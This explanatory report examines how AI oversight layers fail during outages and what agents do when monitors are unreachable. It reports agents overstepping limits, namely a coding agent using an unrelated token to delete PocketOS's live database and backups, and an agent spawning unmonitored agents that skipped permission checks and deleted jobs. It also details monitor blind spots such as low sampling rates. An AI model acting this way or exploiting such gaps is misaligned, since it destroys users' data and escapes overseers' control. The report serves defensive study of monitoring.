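Operators may also disable monitoring during repairs. To relieve the congestion, AWS operators switched off event delivery for two hours in EventBridge, a service that passes notices between customers' programs. OpenAI's engineers had to remove a monitoring service to end their outage. In similar circumstances, a monitor that copies every agent transcript across the network could seem like an obvious thing to switch off. The agents would then run unmonitored unless somebody also paused them.

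### PocketOS: backups within the agent's reach

In April 2026, a small company called PocketOS lost its database and the means of restoring it, although every server was working normally. The database and its backups shared a credential and a delete command. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the event to 24 April.

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and stored its data with Railway, a hosting company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single delete request. The volume held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine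 seconds and also erased the backups.

First-hand accounts from both companies explain how one request could affect so much. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the broadest access possible, to everything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. He lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but doesn't say that they can be limited to one kind of operation. A token for changing the live system's domains might therefore still have been able to delete its data.

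Railway also gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same order through Railway's API, the interface for software, Railway deleted the volume immediately.

The two sides disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Railway's *Backups* documentation warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups" and describes the backups as copy-on-write, meaning they share unchanged data with the original. Abdelwahab says the request set off a "cascading delete", which removes an item and everything attached to it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable". Whether the backups were destroyed or only hidden, the request that deleted the data also removed the customer's access to them.

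PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He published his account before Railway recovered the database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both companies said the data had been restored. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, but Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy it used. Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours too, and delays the deletion of backups.

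An Australian investment fund had escaped a similar loss in 2024, when Google Cloud deleted its infrastructure by mistake. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that copies in other regions didn't help, but a backup with another provider survived. Keeping copies far apart matters less than making sure one command can't delete them all.

After-the-act monitoring relies on someone being able to repair the damage it finds. At PocketOS, the same token that allowed the damage also controlled the ability to repair it. The agent had written instructions against destructive commands, and Crane concludes that such instructions can't be the only safety layer. He wants the token system and the interface that receives the command to enforce the limits, so that they don't depend on the agent's judgement.

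### Outages at AI providers in 2025 and 2026

AI providers publish many short outage notices, and some concern safety tools. OpenAI's Moderation API checks text and images for harmful content. Developers can use it as a monitor that checks each message before the model's answer reaches a user.

OpenAI's moderation service has failed both by itself and together with other products. OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) records that it failed together with an image generator on 9 April 2025. On 5 March 2026, it deteriorated along with several model services and the login system, according to Pingoru's *API Error Rates* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's notice on an outage-tracking site.

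In three other incidents, the notices list only moderation as affected. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025) describes an hour and a half of errors on 6 June. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) covers about 36 hours on 1 and 2 November. Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) reports that the third incident, on 23 April 2026, eased when OpenAI added capacity.

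Failures of moderation alone are more worrying, because the model can still answer. The notices don't include the number of failed checks or whether developers' software allowed or blocked content when a check failed. The only clue to the cause in the notices is that capacity was added.

Anthropic's notices can be just as brief. *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) gives the times of a 35-minute outage on 4 February and the products it affected, but no cause. *Incident History*, a third-party copy of the company's status page, includes a more informative notice. On 11 March 2026, a database slowed down after routine maintenance, and for about three hours new sign-ins failed for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the Console, the website where developers manage their accounts. Programs could still use Anthropic's API, so an agent with a valid key could have kept working while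 an administrator who wasn't already signed in couldn't reach the Console to withdraw the key. The notice doesn't report that this happened to anyone.

None of these notices mentions the classifiers, transcript logs or monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic use to watch their own models. No AI provider appears to have published an outage report in 2025 or 2026 that explains what happened to those systems. This finding is weak because it rests on a modest number of notices from two companies, and another provider may have published such a report.

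### How the cases compare

| Case | First warning | Tools lost or impaired | Out-of-band access | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Three minutes before customers noticed | Access to the control plane, DNS | No emergency route to the API servers | Engineers reduced the load and added capacity until they could remove the telemetry service |
| Facebook, 2021 | Not stated | Remote access, DNS, internal investigation tools | Failed, for reasons not given | Engineers restored the backbone on site |
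| Google Cloud, 2019 | Within two minutes | Debugging tools, some monitoring, customer communication | Not mentioned by name; staff travelled to secure facilities | Engineers halted the maintenance program and rebuilt the configuration |
| AWS, 2021 | Not stated | Real-time monitoring, deployment tools, status page, support cases | Not mentioned | Operators moved or stopped heavy traffic and added capacity |
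| PocketOS, 2026 | None mentioned; the founder contacted Railway within ten minutes | The customer's backups | Not applicable; Railway held offsite copies | Railway recovered the data |

In the two cases with a recorded alert, OpenAI's and Google's, detection took minutes and recovery took hours, so faster alarms would have helped little. A lack of access delayed OpenAI's recovery. Poor visibility delayed Google's by more than an hour, and rebuilding its control plane took about three more.

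These cases can't show how often recovery tools fail along with a system, because companies choose which outages to write about. AWS lists only five public summaries for events from September 2021 through its large outage in October 2025. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) counts 99 incidents since the site began tracking that service in April 2026, most of which will never get a full report. An outage that engineers fix in five minutes with working tools is unlikely to get one, so the published cases probably make joint failures look more common than they are.

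The companies also wrote most of these accounts themselves. Outsiders can check some facts. For instance, measurements by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes match Facebook's statement that its backbone failed before its DNS did. But such measurements can't show why the out-of-band access failed, and when Communications of the ACM asked Facebook about the faulty audit tool, the company declined to add anything to its post. Even one company's accounts can differ. Google's incident report puts the first alert at two minutes, while a Google executive quoted in Fierce Network's *Google pinpoints root cause of Sunday's outage* said that engineers detected the problem "within seconds". The main accounts of the PocketOS incident come from a customer and a supplier in dispute, and the customer had contacted lawyers.

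The four outages differ most from AI oversight in what the tools measured, which was the health of services, such as whether requests succeed and how long they take. AI monitors use the same networks, logins and storage, so they should fail in fairly similar ways. But they probably wouldn't detect problems as quickly, because a failing service produces errors that automatic alarms can count, while an agent doing the wrong thing may produce none. For example, Railway's system accepted the order to delete PocketOS's database as a valid request, so a health monitor would have counted it as a success.

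## How does anyone find out that an oversight layer has stopped working?

When a cloud service fails, customers notice quickly because their requests stop working. An after-the-act monitor has no customers to notice its failure. Its alerts stop, so a week without alerts can mean that the agents did nothing worth flagging, that the monitor has crashed, or that its messages aren't reaching anyone.

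Messages can be lost between people as well as between machines. Carlucci and colleagues describe a type of scenario in which a signal exists at its source but is delayed, queued or lost before it reaches the person in control. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar cites a real example. According to OpenAI's own report, one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026, but nobody escalated the finding.

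### How much a quiet week means

Silence is better evidence of a fault when people expect many alerts. Anthropic's offline pipeline sends researchers about 50 sessions a week. If these sessions arrive independently at that average rate, the chance of a week with none is e⁻⁵⁰, effectively zero, so an empty queue would mean something had broken.

But a fault may stop flags from only one kind of traffic. Suppose one internal tool normally accounts for one of the 50 weekly flags. Even if the oversight layer is working, the chance that the tool produces no flags in a given week is e⁻¹, or 37 percent, and nobody would notice the total falling from 50 to 49. The chance of five such weeks in a row is below one percent, but only someone who counts flags separately for each tool would see the pattern.

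Sampling makes a lack of alerts even harder to interpret. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's second monitor reads only 0.2 percent of tool-using traffic from outside the common coding tools, and that all the cyber incidents behind the company's raised risk rating occurred in that traffic. If an incident takes 50 exchanges and the monitor samples each one independently, it has about a 10 percent chance of reading at least one. The first monitor covers some of the same traffic, which improves the odds, but a working monitor can still miss an incident because it never reads any of the exchanges involved.

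### Why a timeout can't separate slow from dead

The usual way to detect a crashed component is to assume it has crashed if it doesn't respond within a fixed time. Suppose a monitor sends a short message every ten seconds, and another program raises an alarm after thirty seconds without one. The monitor may have crashed, it may be processing a very long transcript, or the network may be congested, and the other program has no way to distinguish these cases from the missing messages alone.

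In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg formalized this problem for systems with no upper limit on how long a message or computation can take. No timeout is safe in such a system, because a working component can always take longer. They therefore accepted that failure detectors make mistakes and asked which mistakes a system can tolerate.

Chandra and Toueg described failure detectors by two properties. Completeness means that a detector eventually suspects every crashed component and never stops suspecting it. Accuracy limits how often it suspects components that are working. Either is trivial alone, since a detector can be complete by suspecting everything or accurate by suspecting nothing. They proved that a group of computers can still agree on a decision if most of them keep working and the detector is complete and, from some unknown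 moment on, no longer suspects at least one working computer.

A detector can lengthen its timeout after each false alarm. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false alarms stop. This is enough to guarantee that the computers finish their task, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. A coding agent can delete forty jobs in seconds, so a company has to base its timeout on how much damage the agent could do while the detector waits, and accept some false alarms. The company has to decide separately what the agent should do during that wait.

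The theory also covers only components that stop completely. A monitor that keeps running but no longer does its job can pass every timeout.

### Heartbeats, watchdogs and planted events

The message every ten seconds is a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence shows that the sender, or the path from it, has failed. But the part of a program that sends heartbeats is often separate from the part that does the work, so a monitor can keep sending heartbeats on time while the part that reads transcripts is stuck.

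A watchdog timer is a counter, often built into the hardware, that restarts the machine unless the program resets it in time. It works without a network or anybody watching. But a program stuck in a loop that includes the reset will keep resetting the timer, and a restart doesn't help if the program then loads the same wrong setting.

Engineers can make a heartbeat more informative by having the monitor send it only after finishing a transcript, and include the number of transcripts it has read and the age of the oldest one waiting. Someone can then compare the number read with a separate count of sessions from the agent's own software. Unlike a plain heartbeat, this comparison would reveal the loss in the earlier example, in which a bug dropped very long sessions before they reached the monitor.

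A more thorough check is to plant a test event, which is a harmless imitation of something the monitor should flag. In the running example, a test agent could delete forty dummy jobs every day, and a program could check that a warning reaches the reviewers' queue. This tests the logging, the monitor, the sorting of flags and the delivery of the alert together.

A test event has to pass through every stage of the oversight pipeline. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Anthropic's evaluation of its own pipeline. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. A test that ended at the first stage would have missed that loss.

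Sampling also limits how well planted events work as a test. At a 0.2 percent sampling rate, a team would need to plant about 1,500 events for a 95 percent chance that the monitor reads at least one. The team could mark its test events so that the monitor always reads them, but the test would then bypass the sampler, which may be the broken part.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
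| Heartbeat | A crashed sender or a broken path | A program that runs but does no useful work |
| Watchdog timer | A program that has frozen completely | A loop that still resets the timer, wrong settings, lost messages |
| Comparing counts | Transcripts that never reached the monitor | Transcripts that the monitor read and misjudged, traffic missing from both counts |
| Planted event | A break anywhere on the path the event takes | Faults on other paths, and events unlike the planted one |

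Whatever receives these signals can also fail. Many teams that use Prometheus, an open-source monitoring program, set up one alert that fires all the time and send it to an outside service, which contacts the engineers when the alert stops. This only works if the service doesn't share the company's network, login system or power.

### FirstEnergy, 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, began in Ohio, where power lines sagged into trees and an alarm program had stopped without anyone noticing. The US–Canada task force's 2004 final report reconstructs the afternoon minute by minute.

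FirstEnergy, the local utility, relied on software that sounded an alarm in the control room when equipment developed a problem. The last alarm came at 2:14 pm Eastern time. GE, the software's supplier, later traced the failure to two processes that wrote to the same data at the same moment and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The program was still running, so its failure set off no warning. Unprocessed events piled up, and at 2:41 the server went down. A backup server took over automatically, but the stalled program was transferred to it, and it failed 13 minutes later.

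The server failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the system. By 3:08 their diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The IT staff didn't check with the control room whether the alarms worked, and the operators there didn't ask because they didn't know anything was wrong with them.

Other people gave FirstEnergy's operators clues that their alarms had failed. At 2:32, a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operators had seen no alarm for it. Three major lines then failed at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. The operators and the IT staff did not discuss the failed alarms until about 3:42. By 4:06, the failures were spreading out of control.

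According to the task force, operators who know their alarms are out can still check the system by hand, screen by screen. FirstEnergy's operators didn't do so because they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

The regional grid organisation, the Midwest ISO, might have caught the problem, but its analysis tool was not working for much of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off the tool's automatic runs to fix a fault and forgotten to switch them back on. The tool and FirstEnergy's alarm program shared no hardware and failed for unrelated reasons. A regular check of either would have exposed its failure well before the cascade.

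At FirstEnergy, the server checks reacted 27 minutes after the alarms stopped, and the check at 3:08 gave false reassurance. Sending the software a fake equipment fault every five minutes, and checking that it raised an alarm each time, would have exposed the failure by about 2:19. This applies well to AI, because an AI monitor is also a program that works through a queue of events and can stall in the same way.

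### Anthropic, May 2025 to April 2026

Anthropic's blocking classifiers are before-the-act monitors meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, they didn't run on one large body of traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the lapse in detail, based on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

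The traffic came from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. Requests from the platforms carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off the logging of what they would have flagged, so reviewers received no record. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, and the fault lasted until April 2026. It affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people.

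Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic says many vendors couldn't have screened out someone trying to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of them, for example as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

The company still had the raw transcripts, so it could look for harm afterwards. It had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every human message from the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

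- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises
- 62 came from neither

Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could be put to both harmless and harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

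The review is good evidence against widespread, obvious misuse but weaker evidence against subtle misuse, because it relied on one language model, Sonnet 5, to choose which transcripts people would read. The Next Web's account mentions no check of the transcripts Sonnet 5 had cleared. Such a check would have given some idea of how much the model missed.

An ordinary failure alarm probably wouldn't have found this fault. The classifiers had never run on these platforms, so the number of flags never fell, and their heartbeats would have looked healthy because they were working normally elsewhere. When Anthropic wrote its February risk report, while the gap was still open, it hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

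The red-teaming exercises could have exposed the failure. They had produced hundreds of conversations that a working classifier would probably have flagged, but no flags reached a reviewer. These conversations were in effect planted events, but apparently nobody compared the flags they should have caused with the flags that arrived. One test message per platform on the day the safeguards launched would have been enough to detect the failure.

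Anthropic concluded that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. That inference is reasonable, because when one gap stays open for eleven months, the methods for finding gaps are probably missing others too.

In another example from the same report, according to thezvi, misconfigured filters had failed to remove a set of unwanted transcripts from Anthropic's training data for several model generations. The company noticed while investigating the behaviour of a recent model. In a further case, which ai.rud.is also describes, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and weren't monitored either. Anthropic found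 out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. It has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass. In August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of Anthropic's sensitive clusters.

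### How often to test

Chemical plants have long dealt with protective equipment that can fail silently. A valve meant to shut off a pipe in an emergency may sit unused for years, and nobody knows it has stuck until they try to close it. Plants therefore run proof tests, in which they periodically operate the equipment to check that it still works.

A simple formula relates the test interval to the protection lost. If a layer suffers silent failures at a rate λ (lambda), and a team tests it at intervals of T, the average share of time it is down is

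average unavailability ≈ λT/2

A failure can occur at any point between two tests, so on average it remains hidden for half the interval. The chance that one occurs during the interval is about λT, which gives λT/2. With one silent failure a year, the results are:

| Test interval | Average time down | Hours down per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | about 4% | about 365 |
| Weekly | about 1% | about 84 |
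| Daily | about 0.14% | about 12 |
| Hourly | about 0.006% | about half an hour |

The approximation is accurate only when λT is small. For yearly tests, it gives 50 percent, while the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), gives 37 percent.

The formula also assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, that every test finds every fault, that repair is immediate, and that testing takes no time and causes no damage. Finally, it assumes that the layer works at the start, but Anthropic's classifiers on the feedback platforms were off from the first day. A test schedule therefore has to begin with a test of every path at installation.

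Repairs add the failure rate λ times the average repair time to the fraction of time the layer is down. If repairs take eight hours, a layer tested daily is down 0.23 percent of the time instead of 0.14 percent. If they take a week, repairs alone add almost 2 percentage points, and more frequent testing hardly helps.

Imperfect tests are a bigger problem. Suppose the daily test can detect 90 percent of faults and only a yearly audit can detect the rest. The layer is then down about 5 percent of the time, more than thirty times as much as with a perfect daily test, and nearly all of that downtime comes from faults the daily test can't detect. Running the same test hourly would therefore help little, and the company would do better to add a different test, such as one that uses another traffic path.

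Some tests also take the layer out of service. If each test takes it down for five minutes, daily tests add about 30 hours of downtime a year to the 12 in the table. With one silent failure a year, total downtime is lowest when tests are √(2 × 5 minutes × 1 year), or about 38 hours, apart. Planted events normally leave the monitor running, but testing a shutdown mechanism may mean stopping useful work.

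When monitors share a dependency, testing them at different times reveals a shared fault sooner. If a team tests two monitors every Monday, a shared fault can disable both until the following Monday. If it tests one on Monday and the other halfway through the week, the first test after the fault reveals it, which halves the average time that both are down. This schedule needs no extra routine tests, but it relies on whoever finds one monitor dead also checking the other.

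None of these percentages accounts for the possibility that dangerous actions cluster during outages. A team has to create outage conditions to find out whether agents behave worse during them.

### Removing a shared resource on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers are available to fix problems. In a rehearsed outage, which is a larger version, a team takes a whole resource offline, such as a data centre or a login system, and practises recovery.

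The company with the coding agent could usefully run an exercise in which it turns off name lookup, which the monitor depends on more than the agent does. The team first writes down that it expects the heartbeat alarm to sound within a minute, the permission check to keep blocking deletions, and the monitor to catch up on the backlog afterwards. It then limits the exercise to one test cluster with dummy jobs and agrees on when it will stop. It also prepares a way to restore name lookup that doesn't depend on name lookup.

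During the exercise, a test agent attempts planted deletions at regular intervals. The team measures:

- how long it takes before a person learns that the monitor is down
- how many planted deletions go through, and how many the monitor flags later
- which of the engineers' own tools stop working
- whether the logs from the outage are complete
- how long full recovery takes

The first result is likely to be the most informative. If the alerting service also uses name lookup, no alarm sounds, and the team has found a shared dependency that wasn't on its map. Repeating the exercise with login, log storage and model serving would show which layers fail together and give the company a rough β for each shared resource, based on its own system.

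Testing on a separate cluster is safer, but it can miss faults that depend on scale, as OpenAI's staging test did in December 2024. A live test is more realistic, but it leaves real agents under weaker oversight for a time and can cause the outage it simulates. In an extreme case, the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 after operators disabled several protections to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a loss of electricity. The stakes are far lower for a coding company, but it should still pause or restrict live agents during such a test and start with the smallest test that could prove its expectation wrong.

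Rehearsals also cover only the events that people think of, and Facebook's drills had never included the loss of its whole backbone.

### What can outsiders check?

People outside an AI company can read its documents, but they mostly can't see whether its monitors are running. Carlucci and colleagues found a fair amount of detail in the public record about access controls, sandboxes and monitoring, but much less about who looks after them. Four kinds of enforcement, including sandboxing and the list of allowed commands, had a named controller but no named author for their rules. Incident reporting had no named owner.

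Such owners may exist inside the companies, but none appear in the record. That absence matters for silent failures, because someone has to notice when exceptions accumulate or a rule stops applying. Carlucci and colleagues point out that code reviewers judge individual changes and wouldn't see the combined effect. Such an owner might catch a problem like an internal-use flag that ends up on 133 million contractor exchanges.

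Under one proposal, companies would regularly report operating figures as well as describe their controls. The figures could include monitoring coverage, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxes. Since some of these could help an attacker, the public would get totals or redacted versions, and an auditor such as a national AI safety institute would receive the full data in confidence.

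Anthropic's August risk report has a section on the limitations of its internal monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, the company removed descriptions of specific weaknesses from the public version to keep them out of search engines and training data. There is a real need for this confidentiality, but it means outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

Whether these figures would have exposed the classifier gap depends on how Anthropic calculated coverage. If it had divided the number of exchanges with a recorded classifier result by the number of all exchanges on its servers, the feedback platforms would have appeared as a large gap. If it had counted only exchanges on platforms known to need monitoring, coverage could have looked complete, because the February report didn't treat the feedback platforms as a risk. An auditor should therefore get the denominator from a source that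 the monitoring team doesn't control, such as billing records.

Outside reviewers with access have found problems. A staff member at the research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which didn't concern monitoring, drew on non-public material and concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.

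Such access depends largely on the company's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can now demand an outside review of the risk reports, but it didn't do so for the August one, as The Next Web reports. Anthropic did ask its model Mythos 5 to review the draft and gave it access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. The model criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified, and Anthropic published the criticism. A review by the company's own model is useful, but it is a poor substitute for an independent audit.

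Politicians have even less information. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had seen unusual activity, including unexpected outgoing network traffic, in its evaluation environments before 23 July 2026. According to the follow-up letter, the company's reply didn't address the question.

A safety case could bring this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and railways have long had to produce safety cases, and AI companies have begun to write them for model releases. Training needs the same scrutiny, because a model can take actions through its tools while it is still learning.

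OpenAI has tied at least one training decision to evidence about its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cites the attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it tested and hardened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to "validate our safeguards" in smaller runs first.

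To show that a monitor will work during such a run, a safety case would need records that somebody else can check. These would include the share of traffic the monitor read, the results of planted events on each path, the date of the last rehearsed outage, and how long each known silent failure went unnoticed. Because the company would produce these records itself, an auditor would also need permission to plant an event on a path the auditor chooses, without warning the monitoring team, and time how long someone takes to respond.

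## What should an AI system do when its monitor or supervisor cannot be reached?

Suppose the alarms have worked, and the company with the coding agent knows that its before-the-act monitor is down. Engineers need twenty minutes to restart it. Meanwhile, the agent sends a request to delete the forty jobs. The software around the agent has to respond within seconds, so the company must have chosen the response beforehand. The software can let the agent continue, either unchecked or with fewer permissions, stop it, or queue its actions until someone can approve them.

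### What each response costs

There is a reasonable case for letting an AI system continue unchecked when its monitor is unreachable. A coding agent mostly reads logs and edits files in its own sandbox, and a working monitor would have approved nearly all of this. If dangerous actions come at random times, few will occur during a short outage. A fail-open check, which lets actions proceed when it is unavailable, also keeps its own failure from stopping the service. If nurses use an AI system to look up drug interactions, an hour without it could harm patients more than an hour of unfiltered answers. The case is weaker if outages make risky actions more likely, and it doesn't hold for actions that nobody can undo.

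Stopping suits those irreversible actions. If the software refuses every deletion while the monitor is down, the company doesn't need to know whether dangerous deletions cluster during outages, because none of them go through. The price is that legitimate deletions wait too. Blocking is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)D

where p is the share of requests that the monitor would rightly have blocked, H is the harm from one of those actions, and D is the cost of holding up one legitimate action. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a delay costs a dollar. If a wrong deletion costs $50,000, letting deletions through costs about $5 per request on average, so the company should block them. If a wrong file edit costs $100, letting edits through costs about a cent, so they should continue. These figures are invented, and D grows as the outage drags on. An engineer barely notices a one-minute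 hold, but a pharmacy can't wait a day for an order.

A sudden stop can also do damage. In one scenario that Carlucci and colleagues list, a command interrupts an operation between its destructive and constructive steps, for example after an agent has deleted an old database table but before it has written the new one. In another, the halted process still holds a lock on a shared resource, so other programs wait for it indefinitely. Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, a condition in which the system can be left without causing harm. To reach one, the agent may have to finish or undo its current operation. The permission check can make this easier by approving the whole operation before it starts.

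Continuing with fewer permissions keeps some of the service running. Carlucci and colleagues propose that when a model's autonomy exceeds what the active safeguards can cover, the company should strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they cover. Losing the monitor creates that situation because the remaining safeguards cover less. The coding agent could keep reading logs and editing its own copy of the code, but lose the ability to delete jobs or merge changes. Carlucci and colleagues' reconstruction also includes a fallback to a weaker, trusted model or to a process run by people.

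Reduced permissions only help if something outside the agent enforces them and keeps working during the outage. An administrator who has lost the control plane may be unable to withdraw a permission, so it is safer to make the smaller set of permissions the default and grant the rest through a lease, a permission that expires unless it is renewed. The restrictions also have to cover indirect routes to the same result. An agent that can't delete jobs might try to free up the machines by restarting them, which would also end the jobs.

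Queueing suits actions that matter but can wait, such as merging code or sending a report to a customer. A reviewer eventually sees every action, but the facts may have changed by then. For example, forty jobs that were dead at two o'clock may be running again at four, so the software should check the job list again after the approval. Later work also often depends on the queued action, so the agent must either wait or build on something nobody has approved.

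A long queue also encourages people to approve things without reading them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones. They recommend that companies monitor high-stakes deployments more heavily than low-stakes ones, instead of letting engineering budgets decide. A single coding agent performs both kinds of action within minutes, so its fallback rules need to distinguish between actions as well:

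| Kind of action | Example | Response while the monitor is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary data, drafting | Reading test logs | Continue, and keep the transcript |
| Changes confined to the sandbox | Editing the agent's own copy of the code | Continue, with a limit on the amount of unread work |
| Changes that others will build on | Merging code | Queue |
| Irreversible changes | Deleting jobs, paying a supplier | Block |
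| Changes to access rights or to oversight itself | Widening the allowlist | Block, with an emergency route for authorised staff |
| Urgent actions that cause harm if delayed | Ordering medical supplies | Hand over to a person |

The last row is the hardest to prepare for, because the company needs enough people who know how to do the work without the AI system. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026. So more of what agents do falls in the lower rows.

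### What products do by default

Software vendors have already made this choice for many of their customers, and they haven't all chosen the same way.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on Azure OpenAI, a service for using AI models through Microsoft's cloud. The filter checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer for content such as violence and self-harm. If the filter is down or doesn't finish in time, the request completes without it. The response has status code 200, the standard web code for success, just as it would if the answer had passed the filter. The difference is an error message in the response's `content_filter_results` field.

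Microsoft advises developers to look for that message. If they don't, the failure will be silent, since users keep getting answers. Developers who want to fail closed can have their program discard any answer that carries the error. This is simple when the answer arrives in one piece, but with streaming, where the service sends segments as the model produces them, a user may already have read the beginning.

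Google's equivalent filter, Model Armor, behaves differently in two of the company's products. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform on which developers build agents fails open, meaning it skips the filter and continues if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in that region. In a region without Model Armor, requests go unfiltered until Google adds the service there. However, a request still fails if it names a filter template that doesn't exist in the region, and the blocking mode still reports permission and quota problems. A customer who sees the integration reject a badly configured request during testing could therefore wrongly conclude that it will also reject requests when the filter crashes.

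Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for workplaces, has the opposite default. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*, administrators can choose to allow or block all interactions while the Model Armor filter is unavailable. If they set up the filter through the API without specifying a mode, the assistant blocks everything, including legitimate requests. Google doesn't count blocked queries as violations of its service level agreement, the contract covering the service's reliability, so customers who choose blocking bear the consequences themselves.

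The documentation doesn't explain why the two defaults differ. One plausible reason is that developers build their own products on the agent platform, and a fail-closed filter would take all those products down at once if it became unreachable. By contrast, an employee who can't reach an assistant for ten minutes can usually do something else.

In Kubernetes, the cluster software in the running example, administrators choose what happens when an admission webhook fails, and they can choose differently for each one. An admission webhook is an outside program that the API server consults before it accepts a change to the cluster. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* lists two values for the setting, which is called failurePolicy. "Ignore" lets the change through when the webhook returns an unrecognised error or doesn't answer in time, and "Fail" rejects it. The default is Fail, and the default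 time limit is ten seconds.

An example in the documentation combines failing open and failing closed. One webhook checks most create and update requests and fails open. Another checks changes to access rights and fails closed, with a "breakglass" exemption for authorised users. A company with a coding agent could use the same arrangement but would need to extend it to deletions. Both webhooks cover only creating and updating, so even when working, neither would check the agent's request to delete forty jobs.

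Add-on software can change the default. Gatekeeper, a widely used policy checker for Kubernetes, sets its webhook to Ignore, which lets changes through when the webhook can't be reached. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*, which documents version 3.17, says the project expects a later audit to find any rule-breaking changes made during an outage. That works for a badly configured server that is still there when the audit runs, but the audit checks only what exists in the cluster, so it won't find forty jobs that an agent has deleted.

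Failing closed everywhere can block the monitor's own repair. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* retells an incident first described by Jetstack, in which an automatic repair replaced the machines that ran a webhook. The webhook's failure policy was Fail and it covered a broad range of requests, so the API server rejected every change the webhook was supposed to check, including those needed to restart it. A fail-closed monitor therefore needs a narrow exception for its own repair, and the agent shouldn't be able to use that exception.

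### A monitor that reads afterwards can't block anything

An after-the-act monitor fails open unless engineers build a separate program that restricts the agent when the monitor falls too far behind. The agent's software sends the monitor a copy of the transcript but doesn't wait for a reply, so the agent keeps acting even when the monitor can't be reached.

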